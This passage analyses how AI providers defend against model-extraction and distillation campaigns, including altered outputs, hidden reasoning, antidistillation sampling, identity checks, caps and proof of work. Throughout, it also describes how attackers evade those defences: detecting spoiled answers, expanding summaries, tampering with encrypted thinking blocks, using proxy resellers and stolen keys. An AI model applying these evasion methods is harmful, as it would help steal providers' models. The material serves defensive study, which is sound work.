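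A provider that detects an attacker can shorten exposure elsewhere by warning providers that haven't noticed it yet. Suppose a network extracts from three providers that would detect it after 5, 15 and 25 days. Without warnings, the exposure totals 45 days. If the first provider warns the others immediately and they can act on the warning, the total falls to 15 days.

This matters because attackers already spread their work across companies. The American agencies describe campaigns that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one, and they recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI still had to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own tools.

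Shared indicators such as network addresses and payment cards lose their value once the attacker replaces them, which is easy to do. A description of the technique stays useful longer, because other providers can train their own classifiers to block it. A technique that works against one company may well work against its competitors, as the replay of encrypted reasoning did.

### Giving suspects worse answers

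An attacker who gets a refusal knows the request failed and can reword it and try again. A provider can avoid giving this feedback by deliberately answering suspicious requests badly without saying so.

The idea is older than the current campaigns. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed it for classifiers. They noticed that existing attacks sent many inputs unlike those the classifier was built for. Their defence first estimates how unusual an input x is, and then mixes two predictions:

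y = (1 − α) × f(x) + α × f′(x).

Here f is the real model and f′ is a second model that gives wrong predictions. The weight α is close to 0 for ordinary inputs and close to 1 for unusual ones. A customer who submits a normal photograph gets the real prediction, while an attacker who submits unusual images gets mostly wrong labels and trains a worse copy on them.

This method tries to detect extraction at the moment of the query, and it fails when the attacker's queries look normal. An extractor who asks a chatbot questions taken from real users would get mostly correct answers. The provider could instead rely on evidence about the account. The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers.

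The main objection comes from the same advisory, which reports that the attackers use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. An attacker can mix in questions with known answers. If the provider spoils 10% of a suspect's answers, and the model would normally get every check question right, 30 such questions have a 96% chance of exposing at least one spoiled answer. If the provider spoils only 1%, the chance falls to 26%, but 99% of the attacker's data is sound. Attackers can also run generated code and check mathematical solutions, and discard what fails.

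Secret alteration also makes a false alarm harder to correct, because an innocent customer sees no refusal to complain about. Anthropic has used both visible and secret interventions. The company said its interventions against distillation attempts are visible to the user, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). A separate safeguard, meant to limit Claude's usefulness for building competing models, operates without notifying the user, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

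## How far do limited or altered outputs reduce what an attacker learns?

Output limiting applies to every answer, starting with the first, so an attacker can't escape it by opening more accounts, slowing down, imitating ordinary customers or using a relay.

Limiting outputs lowers u, the useful share of answers. It can also have an effect that the formula for the amount taken doesn't capture, because if every answer lacks a certain kind of information, an attacker may never learn it, however many answers they collect. Legitimate customers get the limited answers too, so a provider can only remove information that those customers are willing to do without.

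### Withheld scores and probabilities

Confidence scores once made simple models very easy to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues extracted an exact equivalent of a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The model was a logistic regression, so each score gave them a linear equation in its parameters.

If a service returns only the label, an attacker can still search for the boundary where the label changes. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, submits the point halfway between them, and repeats the process on the half in which the label changes. Twenty such queries locate the boundary to about a millionth of the original distance, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A point x on the boundary satisfies θ·x = 0, which is again a linear equation. Hiding the score therefore raises the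 number of queries needed for each equation from one to about 20. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that services returning only labels were still open to harmful extraction.

Language models had a similar weakness. In its last step, a model multiplies a list h of d internal numbers by a matrix W to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W h.

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the hidden dimension d is only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. An attacker who collects more than d complete lists can find d by counting those ways, then work out the output matrix W up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI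 and Google then restricted what their APIs returned.

An attacker can still estimate a hidden probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Measuring a probability p to within a fraction ε of its value takes about (1 − p)/(p ε²) samples, or 9,900 for a probability of 1% and a relative error of 10%. The restriction therefore makes the attacker send thousands of queries instead of one, and better training methods don't reduce that number. But the matrix is only one layer of the model, and the laboratories accused in 2026 wanted skills, which a student model can learn from text alone.

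### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Providers then began to limit the text itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. Anthropic says in its developer documentation that many models now return no reasoning text by default. Customers control that setting, so an attacker can turn the summaries on.

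Anthropic measured how much less a model learns from summaries than from full reasoning. It trained two copies of a model that had only been pretrained to predict text, one on full reasoning and the other on summaries. The first solved 80.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 tasks.

The share of the gain that the summaries removed depends on b, the score the student would have had without either kind of training. That share is 8.6 / (80.4 − b), which is 14% if b is 20% and 42% if b is 60%. Pretrained models usually do badly at long coding tasks, so the smaller share seems more likely. In that case the student learned most of what it could have learned from the full reasoning.

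A much smaller student model also learned a lot from summaries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on the reasoning summaries of three commercial models, then tested it on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
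| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, nearly all the improvement came from the summaries, so a provider that returned only final answers would have prevented it. On MATH, the summaries added between one and five points. The same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH when it learned from the full traces of an open 7-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download. The results therefore show that summaries can teach basic mathematics, but they provide little evidence about the skills that only the best models have.

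Javaheri and colleagues tested a more elaborate attack, in which a weak, freely available model expands each summary and final answer into a full-length trace. The expanded trace doesn't need to match the hidden one, as long as it is equally good for training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on these traces and then continued with reinforcement learning. The table gives Llama's average score on two of the harder mathematics tests. The teacher was an open model, so they could use its full traces for comparison.

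| Copied material | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Expanded summaries | 10.4% | 21.8% |
| Full traces | 13.1% | 21.5% |

The summaries protected the teacher a little when the student was tested right after copying, but not at all after reinforcement learning. Traces that the expanding model wrote without summaries gave the student no lasting benefit, so the useful information must have come from the summaries. Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, where students trained on expanded summaries again ended up performing about as well as those trained on full traces.

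This doesn't settle whether Anthropic's gap of 8.6 points would survive the same treatment. The mathematics problems were easy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden traces had a median length of 175 tokens at the setting used. A summary can keep nearly everything in a trace that short, but it has to leave out much more when a model has worked on a software bug for an hour. A gap also opened in the small student after a second round of copying and reinforcement learning, when it scored 24.3% with full traces and 22.1% with summaries. Anthropic's experiment used a realistic task, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that evaluations of these defences, including Anthropic's, have stopped before reinforcement learning. Finding out how much summaries protect would take an experiment that uses a realistic task and includes reinforcement learning.

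### Preserved thinking

Summaries help only while the full reasoning stays hidden, and in August 2026 researchers showed that outsiders could recover it. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request. Anthropic calls this copy a thinking block. Distillers exploited the exchange by changing the conversation around a block.

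According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now responds by checking that a block of Claude's earlier reasoning returns with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the block, in which case Claude answers without that reasoning.

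A standard way to build such a check is to attach a code that depends on a secret key k and on everything that came before:

tag = MAC_k(system prompt, tools, messages, block).

MAC stands for message authentication code. Changing a single word changes the correct tag, and nobody can compute the new one without k. The provider can recompute the tag in a tiny fraction of the time it takes to write an answer, without having to judge whether a request looks suspicious.

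With a second check, the API drops a block unless it comes from the account that created it or another account in the same organisation. This makes bans more effective, because a block that the attacker hasn't yet read becomes useless once the account is banned.

The two checks don't yet cover every model and account.

| Models | Conversation check | Account check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
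| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there, and because some developers have to adapt their software. But an attacker who has or buys an older account avoids the conversation check on four of the six models. That loophole should shrink as Anthropic retires those models, since the newest two have no exemption for older accounts.

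Preserved thinking does not change summaries or final answers, which are all an attacker needs for the expansion method that Javaheri and colleagues tested. The attacker can therefore still get the second-best training material, although the defence removes the best.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider may want to show customers a model's reasoning to help them check the answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the teacher model's reasoning but choosing the words so that a student model trained on them learns less.

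A language model writes one token at a time by drawing from a list of probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes that list. If p(y) is the probability the teacher would normally give to a continuation y, the altered probability is

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(λ s(y)), where s(y) = ∇L · ∇log p_S(y).

Here p_S is the probability that a stand-in student assigns to y, and L is that student's error on some test. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the student's error rises fastest, and ∇log p_S(y) is the direction in which its parameters move when it trains on y. Their product s(y) is positive if training on y would raise the student's error and negative if it would lower it. λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 leaves the teacher unchanged.

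Suppose the teacher chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The first would help the student (s = −1) and the second would harm it (s = +1). With λ = 0.5, the weights become 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 1.65 = 0.66, which normalize to probabilities of about 36% and 64%. A nonsense word that started at one in a million would stay extremely unlikely, which is how the method is meant to keep traces sensible.

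The provider doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so it has to calculate s with a stand-in and hope that the effect carries over. Running the stand-in alongside the teacher also slows generation. Allouah and colleagues found that it took 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. A suitable value of λ also depends on the stand-in. When they switched to a smaller one and kept λ at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%, and they had to lower λ to 0.027 to bring it back to 82%.

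### A student that chooses what to learn from

Savani and colleagues' defence looks strong against a student that treats all traces alike. But an attacker can see the traces before training and concentrate on the good ones. Allouah and colleagues model this as a game in which the teacher suppresses whatever is most useful to the student, and the student gives more weight to whatever useful material is left. In the notation above, the student's best weights are

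w(y) ∝ exp(−η s(y)),

where η sets how selective the student is. This is the teacher's rule with the sign reversed. A trace that dissolves into repeated words gets a low weight, and a clear worked solution gets a high one.

They also derived a cheaper defence from the same game, called Product-of-Experts (PoE). It multiplies the teacher's probabilities by those of the stand-in student:

p′(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−γ) × p_S(y)^γ.

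If the teacher gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, and the small stand-in model gives them 30% and 70%, then at γ = 0.65 the first word's probability falls to about 55%. The method withholds the most information where the teacher has learned something the stand-in hasn't. Because it needs no gradients, generation on GSM8K takes 1.6 times as long instead of 2.9 times.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student |
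|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the selective student's by only five. The teacher also lost five points, so the defence harmed the provider's paying customers about as much as it harmed an attacker training the selective student. On MATH, the student lost 1.8 points and the teacher 0.6, a better trade-off for the provider, although those results varied more between runs.

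Part of the recovery could have come from ignoring garbled text. To check this, Allouah and colleagues generated new GSM8K traces and filtered out those with stray foreign characters or long repetitions before training an ordinary student. The selective student, which saw the unfiltered traces, still did better than this filtered student, by 15.7 points under antidistillation sampling and 12.7 points under PoE. With an undefended teacher it did slightly worse, so the method's gains come mainly from undoing the defence.

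These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could recover. Training the selective student involved only reweighting existing traces, not repeating queries, choosing better questions or rewriting the traces. Libon and colleagues, who also used antidistillation sampling, showed that how well a defence appears to work can depend on how many queries an attacker can make, how many different prompts they have and what the API returns. A claim that a defence halves a student's score is hard to use without those three details.

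### What is left after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also remove the effect of altered traces, because the student model practises on problems and learns from whether its own answers are right. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with two student models and several strengths of antidistillation sampling. They averaged each score over three mathematics tests.

| Copied traces | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after copying | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, after copying | Llama-3.2-3B, after reinforcement learning |
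|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low strength | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild strength | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High strength | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the Qwen student, the mild defence created a gap of 7.3 points after copying, but reinforcement learning eliminated it. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests without reinforcement learning can give a false sense of security. However, this student scored 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 40.6% when it first copied unaltered traces. Since copying added only 0.3 points to the final score, the defence had little to protect.

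The Llama student is the better test, because copying unaltered traces left it 3.6 points ahead of a student that had copied nothing, measured after reinforcement learning. The defence still worked on the Llama student. At low strength, the gap between copying unaltered traces and copying altered ones grew from 1.4 points before reinforcement learning to 5.6 after it, and the student that copied altered traces finished below one that had copied nothing.

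However, the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% at low strength and 30% at mild strength, both relative to its usual score. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that the student did badly simply because its teacher had become less accurate. Weaker settings, which a provider might tolerate, had no clear effect on this student even before reinforcement learning. So the defence doesn't always fail, but in these tests it worked only at strengths that a company selling answers would be unlikely to accept.

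### Attempts to keep the traces readable

Accuracy alone doesn't measure what a provider's customers lose, because a model can reach the right answer through a trace that makes no sense. Allouah and colleagues give an extreme example from a method that rewrites traces after the model has finished. Ma and colleagues, who designed the method, reported that it cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. In the training data Ma and colleagues released, the rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to two, which is too short for a student to learn much reasoning from or for a customer to check.

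*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tests a more selective version called TARS. It measures how much attention each sentence in a trace receives later, to find the sentences that strongly influence the rest. It then deletes up to a set number of them, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. Such sentences guide the reasoning without stating facts or results, so the trace should still read well without them.

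TARS leaves the teacher's accuracy on MATH unchanged at 54.7% by design, because it edits only the reasoning and never the answer. An AI judge scored the quality of the original traces at 4.62 out of 5, and the score fell to 4.34 after five deletions and 2.56 after thirty. GSM8K traces are shorter and lost quality sooner, dropping from 4.89 to 3.12 after ten deletions. Students learned less as the deletions increased, and asking the teacher several times and keeping the longest response didn't help them. But at the most protective settings, the customer no longer gets a usable explanation.

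In October, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, moved computation from answering to training. Their method, CALA, adds a small component to a finished teacher and trains that component to shift probabilities among words that are already likely. It needs the stand-in student only during that training. On their hardware, a batch of answers took 31.5 seconds with CALA, 25.8 with the unprotected teacher and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling.

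The two defences were compared on GSM8K at settings that gave similar teacher accuracy. The tests also included an attacker who discards the 20% of traces that are least natural according to the student's base model.

| Approximate teacher accuracy | Student, CALA | Student, antidistillation sampling | Filtering student, CALA | Filtering student, antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
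| 84% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| 79% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

CALA does better than antidistillation sampling at the settings a provider might use, but its lead shrinks to about three points once the attacker filters the traces. At the strongest setting, the student recovers more than ten points through filtering. In a blind check, only 36 of 50 CALA traces had strictly valid reasoning, compared with 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dao and colleagues leave open how CALA would do against an attacker who paraphrases the traces or checks them with a verifier.

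*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid any loss of quality. As Hartman and colleagues describe it, the method links the random draws behind answers to similar prompts from different accounts. Each answer is still an ordinary draw from the teacher model, so a single customer notices no difference. But sixteen accounts that ask the same question may get much the same solution instead of sixteen different ones.

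That would hurt an attacker who has few good prompts and relies on repeated answers, which Guha and colleagues found useful as extra training data. An attacker with many different prompts would presumably lose much less. The method should also do little against someone who can collect enough answers from one account, because the links are between accounts.

### Which gains are likely to last

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a defence applied to every answer can't stop distillation in general, because a reader and a student model need the same information. A researcher who asks for a proof needs all its steps, and so does a laboratory that wants to make its model better at proofs. If the provider keeps the steps and changes only the wording, the attacker can have another model rephrase them. If the provider removes steps, the researcher gets a worse proof and may go to a competitor.

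Providers can remove some outputs that customers hardly miss and that an attacker can't restore by training more cleverly. Few customers needed complete lists of token probabilities, and none needs to open an encrypted thinking block. Withholding a whole subject can work the same way. Claude Fable 5 declines many cybersecurity requests for safety reasons, and Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills.

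Altered traces look like poor value by comparison, because the provider pays for them on every answer. In the earlier example, a service answers 100 million queries a day, 50,000 of them hostile. If PoE adds 64% to the cost of each answer, as it did to generation time on GSM8K, the provider spends the cost of 1,280 ordinary answers for each hostile answer it alters. With CALA, which adds about 22%, the figure is 440. The attacker needs to apply counter-measures only to its own data, and Javaheri and colleagues describe expanding traces as cheap compared with the reinforcement learning that follows.

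Summaries fall in between. They probably won't keep a capable laboratory from learning, but they make the attacker do extra work and put little burden on the provider. If the SWE-bench student could make up its 8.6-point shortfall by training on more summaries, and if its gains followed the same curve as those of Khilar's small student, it would need about 1.6 times as many answers with b at 20% and about five times as many with b at 60%. At a fixed query rate, the campaign would take longer by the same factor, giving the provider that much more time to detect it.

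## Can access rules keep extractors out?

Access gating acts earlier than any other defence, because an attacker without an account gets no answers at all. If an attacker runs K accounts and each collects q answers a day, the rate r in the earlier formula is

r = K × q.

Identity checks, regional bans and selective release restrict K. Usage caps restrict q, and prices restrict how many answers the attacker can afford.

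Seven Chinese laboratories collected millions of answers from Claude even though Anthropic did not sell it in China, so access rules alone don't keep a determined company out. They can still make an extraction campaign smaller or more expensive, and some rules do this far better than others.

### Checks on who the customer is

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI started a check called Verified Organization in April 2025 that unlocks its more advanced models. In the current version, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask a company for its registration number and official documents, and a person for an original government ID and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so an attacker who wants 5,000 verified accounts needs 5,000 people's documents, real or forged.

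A customer who fails the check keeps whatever access they already had, so the check protects only the products that require it, and an attacker can still distil the others. The check also establishes who opened the account, but someone else may end up with the answers, for example when the account belongs to a shell company with genuine papers.

Anthropic's lightest check is a code sent to a phone. Anthropic rejects a number that another account has already used, but the customer can enter a different one, and phone numbers are cheap. Most customers never face a stricter check, which starts only after Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Anthropic can then demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. It doesn't accept photocopies, scans or digital IDs.

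Regional bans work on the same principle with a cruder test. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to businesses controlled by owners in places such as China, including any more than 50% owned from there, wherever they operate. Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report about a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. In Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an Anthropic executive puts the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

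The ownership rule stopped extractors from getting access openly, but they could still get it covertly. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's 2026 relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A provider can judge a customer's location only from network addresses, payment details and documents, and a proxy service supplies false ones.

### Release to selected customers

A provider can also withhold a model from the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but held it back, partly because it considered the model too good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. All the attacks it described targeted models that anyone could buy access to.

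With selective release, a stranger can't open an account. An attacker would have to steal a chosen customer's credentials or persuade that customer to pass answers on, and a provider can watch a short list of organisations much more closely than millions of accounts. The absence of detected attempts is good but not conclusive evidence that this works, because a careful thief using one customer's key might leave no sign that Anthropic would recognise as distillation.

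The protection lasts only until general release. In June, about two months after revealing Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Zhipu later tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills. Selective release therefore delays extraction, but the provider has to turn away nearly all its potential customers in the meantime. That is easier to justify when the provider has another reason to hold the model back, as Anthropic did.

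### What a daily cap would have cut

A cap limits q, so its effect depends on how many answers each account was collecting. Alibaba's campaign made 151 million exchanges through 3,500 accounts over about 90 days, an average of roughly 480 per account per day. The table shows the effect of a cap of 100 per account per day on that campaign and on three others for which Anthropic reported the number of both exchanges and accounts.

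| Campaign | Accounts | Average per account per day | Cut from a cap of 100 | Accounts needed to restore the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3,500 | 480 | 79% | 16,800 |
| Zhipu, ten days of trace extraction | 273 | 282 | 65% | 770 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 13 | None | No more |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | 6 | None | No more |

The Alibaba row is a rough estimate because it uses the number of accounts active at the campaign's peak, 3,500. If 5,000 accounts had been active every day, each would have averaged 336 exchanges a day, and the cap would have removed 70% of them. At the peak, the accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each, and the cap would have removed 88%.

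The averages also don't show how evenly the accounts were used. If a few of Moonshot's accounts sent most of the relay's traffic, the cap would have stopped some of it. But if the traffic was spread evenly, a cap would have to limit each account to about one request a day to cut the relay's traffic by four-fifths, and no customer would pay for a service that restricted.

The main weakness of caps, shown in the last column, is that they are useful only if accounts are hard to get. Alibaba could have restored its full volume with about 16,800 accounts, and Anthropic had already found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 at once.

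A provider can make accounts harder to replace by giving new ones a lower limit. Suppose an account can send 20 queries a day for its first 30 days, and the provider then bans it. The attacker gets at most 600 answers from it, compared with 14,400 if the limit were 480 a day. Attackers can respond by opening accounts months ahead or buying old ones. But each account then has to go unnoticed for a month before its limit rises, and if the provider finds the pool during that month, the attacker loses all the money and work put into it.

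Providers' actual caps are much looser. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* reports that Anthropic added weekly limits to its paid Claude plans from 28 August 2025, partly to discourage account sharing and resale. The $200 plan still allowed 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 with the larger Opus 4. Al-Sibai's *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits* reports that before the weekly limits, the top plan allowed 900 messages every five hours, or 4,320 a day, nine times what the average account in Alibaba's campaign sent.

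Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of users. Users on its Max plans could buy more use at ordinary API prices, so a limit like this only raises costs for a well-funded attacker.

### Prices, and who pays them

Flat-rate subscriptions can make extraction very cheap. Anthropic said one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan, which works out to a cent or less per dollar of use. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, and they advise providers to compare each subscription's price with its usage. A weekly cap removes much of the discount, and charging for every query removes all of it.

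Charging the full price doesn't necessarily deter a laboratory, because the answers may be worth more to it than they cost. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic in its fight against distillation. So at least some of the people behind that traffic were willing to pay. Others used stolen cards, so the price didn't deter them.

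Raising prices for everyone would also drive away ordinary customers, who gain less from each answer than a laboratory that can train on it. Ideally, a provider would charge more only for the queries that reveal the most about the model.

### Proof of work

Proof of work is an attempt to do this with computing time instead of money. Dziedzic and colleagues took the idea from defences against spam and server flooding, where a small puzzle costs an ordinary user almost nothing but becomes expensive for someone who sends millions of messages. Their version, published in 2022, handles each query as follows:

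1. The server estimates how much its answer would reveal about the model's training data.
2. It sends the customer a string S and a number b, which is higher for more revealing answers.
3. The customer's computer looks for a suffix X such that the hash of S followed by X starts with b zeros. A hash is a scrambled number computed from a text, and the only way to find a suitable X is to keep trying.
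4. The server checks X with a single hash and returns the answer.

On average, the search takes 2ᵇ attempts. Each extra zero doubles the work, so seven extra zeros make a puzzle 128 times as hard.

The estimate in the first step comes from a privacy method called PATE, in which several models, each trained on a different part of the data, vote on the answer. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data and so reveals little about that part. If the vote is split, the answer reveals more, so the customer gets a harder puzzle.

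Dziedzic and colleagues set the system so that legitimate users' queries took at most twice as long. CopyCat, an attack that trains a copy of an image classifier on the classifier's answers to large numbers of unrelated pictures, took 100 times as long, which would turn an hour of querying into more than four days. The answers stay exactly as accurate as before, which is the method's main advantage over altering outputs.

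The hundredfold difference depends on the attacker sending unusual queries. Unrelated pictures tend to split the vote, but ordinary-looking questions, including everything a relay forwards, would get the ordinary puzzle. PATE also suits a classifier that picks one label from a list, whereas a chatbot writes thousands of words. Training several large models just to compare their votes would be far too expensive. Laboratories also mostly want the model's skills, and a clear worked solution can teach a skill while revealing hardly anything about the training data.

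Proof of work costs a large campaign very little unless the defender can reliably give attackers harder puzzles. Suppose every query to Claude required ten seconds of work on one processor core. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have needed about 420,000 core-hours, or roughly 200 cores running for 90 days. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that is $21,000. Every legitimate customer would also wait ten seconds longer for each answer.

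If a puzzle's difficulty depends only on the query, spreading queries across many accounts doesn't reduce an attacker's total work, which is an advantage over a cap. But an attacker with more computers can solve the puzzles in parallel and avoid a longer wait. If the provider instead made puzzles harder as an account's queries added up, the attacker could return to the easiest level by opening a new account.

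Dziedzic and colleagues also suggest charging more for queries that reveal more about the model. This suits language models better, since their providers already bill for use. Anthropic does a simple version of this by charging for blocked extraction attempts, but the charge covers only attempts that a classifier recognises.

### Routes around the rules

Most of the accused laboratories bought access from proxy services, known in the Chinese market as transfer stations, instead of applying for accounts in their own names. The proxy operator opens accounts with false identities and stolen or virtual cards, and forwards requests from anyone who pays. The laboratory never goes through the model provider's checks, and when the provider bans an account, the operator has to replace it.

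Anthropic's September report describes an account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Someone created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before use and connected through servers in the United States. Its logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used, which gave Anthropic some evidence, but only because it had already found that group.

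A stolen key gets past identity checks because it belongs to a customer who has already passed them. The same report describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They were not distilling Claude, but an extractor could also use a stolen key, and the key's owner would get the bill.

Laboratories can also become resellers. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its owner. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations for training. If so, the customers supply realistic questions and help pay for the answers.

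The hardest route to close needs no access at all. The records that SenseTime bought came from applications and routing services that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. With M for the number of useful answers an attacker buys this way, the total becomes

N = (r × T × u) + M.

A cap or a faster ban reduces only the data that extractors collect by querying the model directly. With a purchased conversation, the original user had permission to query the model, had an honest reason and may not know about the sale, so the provider has no hostile query to detect and no extractor's account to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also describes purchased conversations as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

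A laboratory that buys records, however, can't choose the questions, ask a follow-up or have the model grade its student model's latest attempts. Output limiting still works, since a record contains only what the provider showed the user. Anthropic's account check also makes the encrypted reasoning in a record useless to a buyer, on the models it covers.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and an attacker will use whichever has the weakest checks. Anthropic reported in February that proxy networks spread their traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban could stop them. If four platforms each allow a customer 100 queries a day and don't compare records, one customer can send 400 a day.

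Rules built into the model's API are easier to apply across platforms. Anthropic's restrictions on editing conversations around Claude's reasoning cover new accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as well as its own platform. Identity checks are harder to standardise because the cloud company holds the customer's documents and payment details. The Tribune reports that Anthropic considers the cloud companies' cooperation necessary.

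Resellers are another problem, because thousands of people may use a single account. The American agencies describe aggregators that automatically hide information about their users. A reseller could instead assign each customer a stable code and send it with every request that customer makes. The provider could then cap each customer's use, or ban one customer, without learning anyone's name.

But a dishonest reseller could invent the codes, so a provider would also have to check the reseller itself, including who owns it, where its customers are and whether it keeps their conversations. An ownership check might have exposed MiniMax's shell company, but it wouldn't catch an independent business that resells access honestly and then quietly sells its records.

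### What an account has to cost

In principle, gating can stop an extractor before it gets its first answer, when the provider has lost nothing. Selective release comes closest to doing that. For models on public sale, the 2026 campaigns suggest that gating mainly makes accounts more expensive, because the laboratories got in anyway and replaced the accounts they lost.

A higher price can still be a good defence if each account yields little. If p is the price of an answer, a the cost of obtaining an account, and n the number of answers the attacker gets from that account, then

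cost per answer = p + a/n.

Identity checks raise a, while caps and fast bans lower n. The table shows what the accounts alone would cost for a campaign as large as Alibaba's, assuming an account costs $10 without an identity check and $100 with one.

| Rules | Answers per account | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 answers a day, ban after 30 days | 14,400 | 10,500 | $105,000 |
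| Cap of 100 a day, ban after 30 days | 3,000 | 50,300 | $503,000 |
| Cap of 100 a day, ban on the first day | 100 | 1.5 million | $15 million |
| The same, with an identity check | 100 | 1.5 million | $151 million |

A cap alone adds about $400,000, which a large company would hardly notice. Adding first-day bans makes the accounts 30 times as expensive. The bans also depend on the cap, because without it an attacker could rush thousands of queries through a new account before losing it.

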